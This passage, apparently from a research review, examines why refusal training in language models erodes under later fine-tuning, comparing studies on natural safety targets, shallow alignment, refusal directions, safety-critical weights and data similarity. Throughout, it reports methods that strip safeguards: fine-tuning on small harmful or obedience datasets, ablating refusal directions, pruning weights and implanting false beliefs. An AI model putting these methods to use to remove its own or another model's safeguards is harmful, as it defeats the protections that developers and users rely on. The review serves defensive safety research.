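Zhang and colleagues' remedy is Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which replaces stock refusals with responses closer to what the model would write anyway. For SFT, the assistant version of the same model is instructed to analyze how and why the request is harmful and to respond accordingly. The Qwen and Llama assistants tended to give stock refusals, so the researchers first weakened that tendency in the copies that wrote the training data. For Llama, this cut the share of responses opening with a conventional refusal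 phrase from 93.9% to 0.2% and raised the average response length from 36 words to 117.

DPO needs pairs of responses. NEST samples 50 responses to each prompt from the model it is about to train, so the model can already produce every candidate. One scoring model rates each candidate's helpfulness, *r*, and another rates its harmfulness, *c*, which is negative for safe responses. The preferred response is the safe candidate with the lowest *r* × *c*. A safe explanation with *r* = 2 and *c* = −3 scores −6, so it is chosen over a curt refusal with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = −3, which scores −1.5. The rejected response is normally the most harmful candidate. NEST skips prompts with no safe candidate, which removed 34% of prompts for one model and about 11.5% for each of two others.

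### Safer at the end, or slower to erode?

In the main SFT test, the researchers trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, with a different set of harmful instructions for each model. The harmful instructions were paired with fixed refusals, ordinary answers from the assistant version, or NEST responses. Every model then trained on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench before and after this later training, with the rise in percentage points in parentheses.

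| Base model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary answers | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 (+25.6) | 46.5 → 63.8 (+17.3) | 28.8 → 58.7 (+29.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 (+62.6) | 18.3 → 73.2 (+54.9) | 10.5 → 70.1 (+59.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 (+38.0) | 37.7 → 68.7 (+31.0) | 35.1 → 60.6 (+25.5) |

NEST ends with the lowest harmful rate on all three models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as better retention. Measured by points lost, however, NEST clearly retained more than fixed refusals only on Llama, where its lead grew from 7 points to 19. On Mistral, NEST lost 3 points less than fixed refusals, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. On Qwen, it lost 4 points more. The pattern is the same in log-odds, with losses of 1.05 for NEST and 1.70 for fixed refusals on Llama, 2.99 and 3.02 on Mistral, and 1.26 and 1.12 on Qwen.

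The results for the ordinary answers don't fit the account well. Models trained on these answers lost the fewest points on both Qwen and Mistral, even though the Mistral one produced less natural text than the NEST model by the paper's own measure, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 2.8.

Differences in perplexity might explain why NEST helped on Llama and not on Qwen, but Mistral doesn't fit that explanation. On Llama, perplexity was 38.4 with fixed refusals and 3.6 with NEST, while on Qwen the figures were only 5.4 and 2.5. Mistral had a gap about as wide as Llama's, 30.0 against 2.8, yet NEST barely slowed the loss there.

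Zhang and colleagues also continued training the Llama models on 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems instead of Alpaca. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 44.4 points (from 60.6% to 16.2%) in the model trained on fixed refusals and by 33.5 points (from 67.7% to 34.2%) in the model trained with NEST. NEST's advantage on Llama therefore doesn't depend on Alpaca's style of instruction. But Llama was the one base model on which NEST had already done clearly better, so this doesn't change the Qwen result.

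The DPO experiments used three models that could already follow instructions. The baseline used preference pairs from a public safety dataset, which an Alpaca model wrote, so this comparison isn't between fixed and natural refusals. Later training again used Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Dataset's own pairs | NEST pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 → 75.4 (+75.3) | 0.2 → 71.3 (+71.1) |
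| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 → 86.8 (+20.5) | 58.1 → 84.4 (+26.3) |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 → 48.5 (+41.0) | 3.5 → 45.8 (+42.3) |

After later training, NEST again had the lower harmful rate on all three models, by 2 to 4 points, but its rate rose more on two of them. On Alpaca-7B, its lead shrank from 8.3 points to 2.4. The starting rates were closest on Mistral, where NEST's rate rose 4 points less. But both Mistral versions started near zero, where the harmful rate is a poor measure of how firmly a model has learned to refuse.

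In all six comparisons, a developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model would get a safer result from NEST. But its refusals clearly eroded more slowly in only one of the three SFT settings, and may have done so in one of the three DPO settings. In the other settings, most or all of NEST's final advantage existed before the later training began.

### Perplexity as a predictor of loss

If improbable wording makes safety fragile, perplexity should predict how much safety a model loses. Zhang and colleagues tested this across their SFT variants, including some meant to extend safety training beyond the first few tokens of a response. They compared perplexity under the original model with the rise in harmful score, a rating from 1 to 5. Within each base model, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67, so perplexity accounted for roughly a quarter to just under half of the variation. With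 all the models pooled, the correlation was only 0.28, and perplexity accounted for about 8% of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, making responses more predictable brought little further benefit.

The perplexities come from what each safety-trained model wrote, not from the responses it trained on. A model that still complies with harmful requests can write natural text but has little safety to lose. One Llama variant trained on fixed refusals had a perplexity of 3.6, and its harmful rate rose by only 4.6 points, from a starting rate of 77.4%. Such cases could produce a correlation between perplexity and loss of safety even if wording made no difference.

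Differences in starting score don't seem to be the main reason for the correlation, however. In the paper's published averages for nine variants per base model, holding the starting score constant raises the correlation to around 0.8 on each of the three base models. The same adjustment weakens the Qwen result, since variants that started safer generally lost more, and NEST's loss was only slightly smaller than its low starting score would predict. The adjusted correlation is the best support for the account in the main experiment. But nine variants is a small number, and on every base model the two with the highest perplexity had trained on fixed refusals. The correlation may therefore show little more than that variants trained on fixed refusals do worse than their starting scores would suggest.

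Fixed refusals also differ from natural responses in length, diversity and grounding (how closely a response follows from the particular request). Length affects perplexity directly. Suppose a base model has a loss of 10 on the first token of any refusal and 1 on every later token. A ten-token refusal then has an average loss of 1.9 and a perplexity of 6.7. A 100-token refusal has an average loss of 1.09 and a perplexity of 3.0, although the base model was just as unlikely to begin it. Longer responses also give a model more safe text to learn from for the same number of examples. Among responses that counted as refusals, those from the Llama model trained with NEST averaged 71 words, compared with 17 for the one trained on fixed strings.

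The diversity of safety responses could affect how quickly they are lost, even if they aren't unlikely under the base model. In Huang and colleagues' theory, concentration on a few responses is enough to speed up the loss.

Zhang and colleagues' cleanest test is a smaller one that uses DPO on Alpaca-7B. They trained four versions with preferred responses from the same pool of safe candidates, changing only how they chose among them: lowest perplexity, highest perplexity, at random, or by NEST's selection rule. The four models started close together, with harmful rates between 11.9% and 14.8%. After later training, safety had fallen by 43.8 points in the low-perplexity version, 47.5 in the NEST version, 49.0 in the random version and 52.9 in the high-perplexity version.

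This is the order the account predicts, and it holds in log-odds too. The model wrote all the candidate responses itself, so the contrast between fixed strings and natural text can't explain the order, although length and diversity still could. The effect is modest, since choosing among candidates by perplexity changed the outcome by at most 9 points, and even the most predictable safe responses lost 44. The published figures don't include the spread across repeated runs, and sampling error from the 520 test prompts alone is about 2 points for each final rate. The paper also doesn't explain why NEST left Alpaca-7B with a starting harmful rate of 13% here but 58% in the main DPO comparison.

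### Unlikely, unfamiliar or contradicted

The closest independent support comes from the chemistry experiment of Feng and colleagues, in which the responses that faded most were those that had been unlikely under the base model. They also offer a mechanism, derived for a simple two-layer linear network. If pretraining has left the network with no features specific to some material, post-training can fit that material only by distorting features that serve other purposes. Later training also uses those shared features, and reverses the distortion. Features specific to the material would survive, because training on unrelated data doesn't change them. Consistent with this, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found in single training runs that benign training removed up to 88% of the effect of one kind of alignment SFT, but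 at most 39% when midtraining on related documents had come first.

This mechanism may not apply to stock refusals. A response can have high perplexity because it is made of unfamiliar material or because it is unexpected in context. "I can't help with that" has high perplexity for the second reason, since it is ordinary English that any base model has the features to produce.

Training that conflicts with what a model already knows can also be fragile when the model is challenged in conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on synthetic documents that treated the claim as true. Claims that were false but conceivable usually survived when the researchers told the model to doubt its training or had a second model argue against them. Claims that contradicted basic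 knowledge were much more brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text containing it. The tests involved no further training, so they show that claims at odds with pretraining take hold less firmly, but not how fast later training would remove them.

A network might find an example unlikely because it contradicts the rest of the data, as a mislabeled example does, or only because it is a rare type. An older experiment separates the two cases. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained networks, mostly image classifiers, on half of a dataset until their predictions matched every label. They then continued training on the other half and recorded when the prediction for each original example stopped matching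 its label. The networks quickly forgot the mislabeled examples but retained correctly labeled examples of rare types for much longer.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence in language models, with the roles of safe and unsafe data reversed. They trained safety-tuned models on a mixture of unsafe examples and ordinary tasks, then trained them on safe examples. The larger models forgot the unsafe examples faster than the ordinary tasks. When the safe examples concerned a different kind of harm, however, the models forgot both at about the same rate.

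Both results suggest that improbability makes a response easiest to overwrite when the later data also pushes against it. Ordinary instruction data pushes against refusal, since the assistant in it always complies. A stock refusal may therefore behave more like a mislabeled example than a rare one, and an equally improbable habit that Alpaca doesn't contradict might last much longer. Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because every target they compare is a response to a harmful request, and the later data pushes against all of them in the same way.

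The perplexity of new training data has a better-established effect on how well a model keeps its old skills. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 assistant on programming problems. Its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 35% when it trained on human-written solutions, but rose by 3% when it trained on correct solutions it had written itself. Training on the human solutions also avoided nearly all of the damage when the loss left out the tokens the model least expected, which made up between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Wu and colleagues attribute this to smaller changes in the model's weights.

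Training on natural safety responses should then also change the weights less than training on stock refusals, which fits their smaller gradients. On the outlier account, this is an advantage because the model has less unfamiliar material to learn. But a small change could also be easy to reverse, and a rival explanation is that safety training is fragile because it changes the model so little.

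## The view that safety training is fragile because it changes too little

If only a small change separates an assistant that refuses from a base model that complies, later training can restore compliance by disrupting that change. The fragility wouldn't depend on how strongly refusal goes against pretraining, and the remedy would be safety training that changes more of the model.

Researchers have looked for this small change in the model's responses, internal activations and weights. Finding it in one doesn't imply finding it in the others. For example, training could change only the first word of a model's answers by adjusting every weight slightly.

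### The first few tokens of the response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. To measure depth, they paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. They then gave this text to an aligned model and its base model, and compared their predictions at each position *k* using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

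*D*(π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*)),

where *x* is the instruction and *y*_<*k* is the answer up to that position. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities to the next token. If the base model is evenly split between two tokens and the aligned model gives one of them 99%, it is about 0.64.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned models continued it much as their base models would. When the base models' responses had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect just by making such openings likely.

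Later training also acts most strongly on these tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama assistant on 100 harmful examples, the largest gradients came from the first few positions, and the harmful rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Benign data produced a similar pattern. With SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the harmful rate reached 22.1% within ten steps and rose little over the next several hundred.

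Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals as a side effect of changing how the assistant opens ordinary answers. The Llama assistant had learned to begin with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the answers in the new datasets lack. Training the model to drop these phrases produces large early updates, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8%, with no change to the safety training. Some of the fragility under benign data may therefore come from an abrupt start to fine-tuning. The gradual start made no difference when the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

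### A few directions in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They disabled refusal in chat models by removing the direction, and made the models refuse harmless instructions by adding it. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a behavior that depends on only one looks easy to lose.

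Later work found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five basis directions in every model they tested, and any combination of these with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and on lack of ability. Each had its own direction, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model can answer a request while still representing it as harmful.

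These results revise the original claim from one dimension to a handful, but refusal still looks narrow. They don't show that safety training created the narrowness. Kissane and colleagues found that the refusal direction of two chat models already worked in their base versions. The experiments also edit activations directly, so they don't show that fine-tuning removes the same directions.

*HARC* (2026) more directly compares a narrow defense with a broader one. The narrow defense changes only a low-dimensional region of a Llama model's activations, and about 160 harmful examples undid it, roughly as many as for ordinary SFT. The broader defense redirects the model's full internal state at two layers and remained partly effective until about 400 examples. The broader change seems to have helped, although the two defenses also differ in other ways.

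### A small share of the weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence about weights. Deleting a particular 3% of an aligned model's weights made its safety collapse, while deleting a random 3% had little effect. Removing low-rank components of the weights (parts that act along only a few directions) could also break safety without making the model less useful.

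These findings suggest that developers could find the safety-critical weights and protect them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such weights are specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then kept only the part of a later fine-tuning update that lay along them. This part had more effect than an equally large part along random directions, whether the later training was on mathematics or on harmful answers. When the later data mixed the two, removing this part reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

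*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests whether freezing layers protects refusal from fine-tuning. Its experiments first found the depth at which copying activations from the intact model into a fine-tuned one restored refusal, then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. After 100 harmful examples, refusal was still near zero in all six models. In one Llama model, copying activations restored refusal at layer 15 before layers 0 to 17 were frozen, and at layers 27 and 28 afterward. Training could evidently disable refusal outside the frozen layers too. Freezing did help when only a few harmful examples had entered the data by accident.

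*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that the damage from benign fine-tuning is in the last layers, where the model turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore the preference even if the damage were in earlier layers.

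The same study found that safety is easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful responses back to 0%. In the Llama model aligned on 10,000 examples, starting each response with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. The second result is weak evidence that the effects of safety training survived, since Qi and colleagues got equally low rates from base models that had never had any. Quick relearning is better evidence, but it also needs to be compared with how a model without safety training responds to the same ten examples.

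### How an update can bend toward safety-critical weights

If safety depends on very few directions in the weights, benign training should rarely affect it. A random update to a model with a billion weights would put, on average, only one part in 100 million of its squared length into any ten directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why benign training breaks safety anyway. They argue an update can start out at right angles to the safety-critical directions and then bend toward them.

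A model with only two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this could happen. Suppose that safety depends only on *y* and falls by ½λ*y*² as *y* moves away from zero. The loss on the new task is −*x* − *cxy*. Both weights start at zero, where the task gradient points entirely along *x*, so the first small step doesn't affect safety. But once *x* has grown, raising *y* also reduces the task loss. Following the gradient for a short time *t* gives *x* ≈ *t* and *y* ≈ *ct*²/2. Safety then falls by about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, a drop that a defense based on checking only the first step would miss.

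Springer and colleagues generalize this using the Fisher information matrix *F*, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes in each direction. They call a direction with a large response one of high curvature. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Nearly all the curvature for a safety skill lies in a few directions, each with curvature of at least λ.
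- The fine-tuning gradient *g* initially has almost no component in those directions (at most ε).
- The gradient turns toward them as training proceeds. Formally, ‖*F*^½ *P* ∇*g* *g*‖ ≥ γ, where *P* keeps only the component in the sensitive directions and ∇*g* *g* is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own path.

Under this condition, early movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by curvature, is at least γ*t*²/2 − ε*t*, up to an error of order *t*³. Safety loss, meaning the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe responses, grows with the square of that movement. The main result is therefore that safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²*t*⁴.

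Under a fourth-power law, the loss grows slowly at first and then accelerates. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues offer this as an explanation for sudden collapses. In the benign runs of Qi and colleagues, however, most of the damage came in the first ten steps, with little afterward. Those runs show no sign of a slow start, though they don't refute the law, which covers only the beginning of training.

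The result also rests on strong assumptions. The aligned model must match the ideal safe responses exactly before fine-tuning, although the researchers say weaker conditions would be enough. Training must follow the gradient continuously, and the model must stay close to where it began. As stated, the theorems also leave an error term in the safety loss that grows as *t*³. When *t* is small, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴, so the law holds only if this term is negligible.

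The theory's most important assumption is that the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions. The resulting loss of safety, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only where this assumption holds. They did not measure γ, because doing so for a large model takes too much compute.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They found that the curvature did lie in a few directions. They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, updates with more overlap generally did more harm. On Llama-3.2-3B, harmfulness on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on mathematics problems, but to 3.65 after training on bad medical advice. The overlap score didn't track harm under LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead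 of the full weights. Because the score uses the finished update, it can show that a damaging update ended up in the sensitive directions, but not that it started elsewhere and bent toward them.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also finds that safety training lowered Fisher curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science skill. But this measure uses gradients on refusals, which shrink when a model predicts refusals well and grow when it stops doing so, so the rise may be a result of lost refusals as much as a cause.

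### Does the prior cause the narrowness?

The pretraining prior isn't part of this geometry, but it may determine how narrow safety training is, because training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, make this argument about the first few tokens. A base model may be unlikely to begin a refusal, but after "I cannot fulfill" it already gives the rest high probability, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the base model gives each token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient from those positions is at most of order √ε and stays small over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes shallow alignment to training signals that weaken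 at later positions.

Measurements in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B support a milder form of this assumption, and Lyu and colleagues interpret them that way. The probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. At that level, the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative, and a token still contributes about half as much to the gradient as a completely unexpected one.

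If this is right, the two explanations for fragility, that safety training changes too little and that it goes against pretraining, largely coincide for ordinary refusals. Safety training changes only the first few tokens of a refusal because only those were unlikely under the base model. Evidence that such refusals erode quickly therefore can't show which of the two is the cause.

Safety training could also be shallow on harmful answers because its data rarely includes them, whatever the base model expects. Qi and colleagues measured depth along harmful answers, but SFT on ordinary refusals contains no such answers. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning to learn from.

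The training method also has an effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning about safety, and preference optimization on three models. Training with reasoning consistently changed how the models computed refusal internally. The prior can't fully explain this, because the method made a difference within each model. No method made refusal both widely spread through the model and easy to correct without reducing general capability.

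### Does deeper training last longer?

The two explanations make opposite predictions about a behavior that is deeply trained but goes against pretraining. The behavior should last if fragility comes from changing too little, and fade if fragility comes from going against pretraining. These predictions are reversed for a shallow behavior that fits pretraining.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They used 256 harmful instructions, along with the model's own answers to ordinary instructions to preserve its other behavior. The model's divergence from the base model increased at later positions in the response, as intended. They then fine-tuned the original and deepened models on the same data. The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses afterward.

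| Later training data | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Deepening helped in every case, but the deepened model also received more safety training. The comparison has no control model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so the improvement may not come from depth. The gap on SAMSum also shrank, to 3.8% against 0.6%, when fine-tuning started gradually.

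More safety training of the ordinary kind can have a similar effect. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, aligned Llama-2-7B on different numbers of preference examples and then fine-tuned each version on mathematics. The harmful rate afterward was 33% for the version with 22,500 examples and 15% for the one with 65,600. The benefit was smaller in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where going from 256 safety examples to 10,000 lowered the final harmful rate of a Qwen model from 72.4% to 67.5%.

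Perin and colleagues also made the safety change larger without making it broader. They found that six directions in each weight matrix were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety, then made the change along those directions 2.25 times as large without further training. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, the harmful rate was 7% instead of 52%, and after fine-tuning on harmful examples it was 9% instead of 63%. Safety training can therefore become much more durable while remaining narrow. This doesn't rule out a pull toward pretraining, because more of a larger change would also remain after such a pull.

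Other attempts to make safety training change the model more deeply have had mixed results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100, but it tests resistance to harmful openings, not to later training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to guide safety training. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations undid the resulting safety, even when all of the conversations were benign.

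*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of a deep but unnatural behavior. It uses a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' approach to refuse partway through a harmful answer. This behavior is highly unnatural because base models strongly tend to continue an answer they have begun. Before further training, the model refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. After 50 training steps on Alpaca, that rate fell to about 10%.

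The contradiction view predicts this result, which suggests that extending refusal to later tokens doesn't make those later refusals durable. Qi and colleagues measured refusal from the start of a response, and their results are compatible with this one because deepening could strengthen a model's ordinary refusals even if the new mid-answer ones soon disappear. But the mid-answer refusals were probably trained much less than the ordinary ones. In the original recipe, 100 tokens was also the longest harmful opening used in training, so the behavior may have been weak at that depth from the start.

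Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that harm remained detectable in the model's activations for far longer than its refusals lasted. After 1,000 steps of benign training, a probe still flagged more than 99% of the harmful answers. A cleaner test of the two views would compare mid-answer refusal with an equally deep behavior that is already natural for base models, such as correcting an arithmetic mistake, with the two matched for amount of training and starting rate.

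## The view that the later training data decides what is lost

Elasticity, improbable wording and shallow safety training are all properties a model has before later training begins. A rival view is that a behavior fades if the later data trains the model to do something incompatible with it, and lasts otherwise. Refusal would then be fragile because nearly every fine-tuning dataset pairs requests with answers, not because base models disfavor it. A behavior that comes naturally to base models should fade just as quickly if the later data opposes it as strongly. The rebound that Ji and colleagues observed also fits this view, since their second dataset taught the opposite of the first.

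### The first fine-tuning experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harmful rates below count only responses rated 5. The starting rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.

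| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The damage depends mostly on how directly the examples train compliance. Training on ten harmless examples of obedience did far more damage than training on Alpaca or Dolly, which contain thousands of ordinary requests. The training settings may exaggerate this contrast for Llama, because its runs on the small datasets used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and both changes also tended to increase the damage from Alpaca.

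Other groups soon found similar results. Yang and colleagues removed models' safeguards with 100 malicious examples, leaving their other abilities intact, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Commercial services may have changed since then. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model gave harmful responses less often, which they attribute to safeguards that OpenAI had added.

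Adding safety examples to the later training data reduced the loss of safety behavior. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, and GPT-3.5's harmful rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the final rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

In these experiments, benign fine-tuning weakened refusal more for some kinds of request, such as those about malware, fraud and political campaigning, than for others. The pattern appeared in both models and with every benign dataset. The view doesn't easily explain this, because all the categories went through the same later training. Either ordinary instruction data happens to oppose some refusals more than others, or the difference was already in the model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety data or the pretraining text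 may have covered the categories unevenly.

### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages safety simply by changing the weights, whatever the data contains. They had a one-billion-parameter Llama model answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers, repeating each run with five random seeds. The model ended with a much lower rate of harmful responses than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it became safer after one pass through the data, but with more training it ended slightly less safe than it began.

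The researchers describe the original answers as human-written, but only Dolly's were. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's. Both sets of answers were new to the Llama model.

Simple mathematics explains why a model's own answers do so little. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y*, the average gradient over answers sampled from the model is

Σ π(*y*) ∇ ln π(*y*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0.

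The updates cancel on average, at least until the model has moved from its starting point or starts to memorize the particular answers it sampled. The control therefore shows that something in the new answers, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, is the main cause. The new answers differ from the model's own in content, length and style, so the control can't identify which difference is responsible. The result is also compatible with elasticity, since data that barely changes a model would give it little chance to revert.

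Another problem is that the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. If the experiments used the base versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the rise in harmful responses may only show that they were learning to follow instructions.

### Similarity between the safety data and the later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether safety is more fragile when the later data resembles the safety data. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and added safety examples that were the most or the least similar to a given later dataset. They counted examples as similar if they produced similar activations in a model without safety training. The table shows the harmful rate before and after training on each later dataset.

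| Later data | No safety data | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 least similar | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 21.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 79.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 48.3% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 39.7% |
| SAMSum | 55.7% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 39.0% | 35.7% |

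Models trained on the least similar safety data ended safer in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by only a few points, and Fraser and colleagues found that runs that differed only in their random seed could end as much as nine points apart. Hsiung and colleagues also report a difference of about ten points with the larger Llama-2-13B, but those models had started about six points apart on average.

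The choice of later dataset made a much larger difference. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful rate was below 45% after training on Alpaca or SAMSum and above 70% after training on 100 harmless requests for lists. The list examples did at least as much damage as the explicitly harmful ones. The researchers attribute this to the uniformity of the list examples, which may lead a model to fit them too narrowly.

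The model with no safety data serves as a control, which most studies of refusal lack. Training on Alpaca lowered this model's harmful rate from 63.3% to 55.3% but raised the rate in every safety-trained model, so the later data moved all of them toward a similar level. After training on SAMSum, the model with 1,000 similar safety examples was no safer than the one with none, so it had lost essentially all the benefit of its safety training.

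Hsiung and colleagues propose that later data similar to the safety data activates the same internal features, so training on it changes the weights that produce safe behavior. But similarity measures only whether the later data involves a behavior, not whether training on it strengthens or weakens that behavior. A dataset of new refusals, for example, would closely resemble the safety data and would presumably strengthen refusal.

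### Examples that conflict with what the model would have written

The size of a training example's gradient measures more directly how far the example pushes a model from its current behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compares training on different fifths of the Dolly dataset, chosen by gradient size. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B started with harmful response rates of 2.1% and 3.2% on AdvBench. These rose to 18.4% and 15.1% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% and 4.9% after training on examples near the median.

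The paper interprets this as elasticity. Training on the large-gradient examples left the models' predictions closer to the pretrained versions', with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for Qwen, and 0.51 compared with 0.68 for Llama. The paper also describes these examples as format mismatches, where the assistant would have answered at length but the dataset's answer is terse. This suggests a simpler interpretation. If a base model is also likely to answer tersely, learning these answers would bring the assistant closer to the base model whether or not the assistant is elastic.

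The damage seems to depend on which examples the model trains on, not only on the size of the updates. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of four tasks gave Qwen2.5-7B an average harmful rate of 36.7%. Capping the size of each gradient lowered this to 31.2%, while training only on examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10.2%. Training on the same number of randomly selected examples gave 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of examples rather than from using fewer of them.

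### Harmless data that trains against refusal

If the later data decides what is lost, harmless examples should damage safety most when they train a model to answer where it would have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three safety-trained assistants in *Safety Offset Learning*. They used harmless requests worded so that the assistant had some tendency to refuse them, paired with ordinary, harmless answers. On AdvBench, the Llama-3.1-8B assistant's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after explicitly harmful ones.

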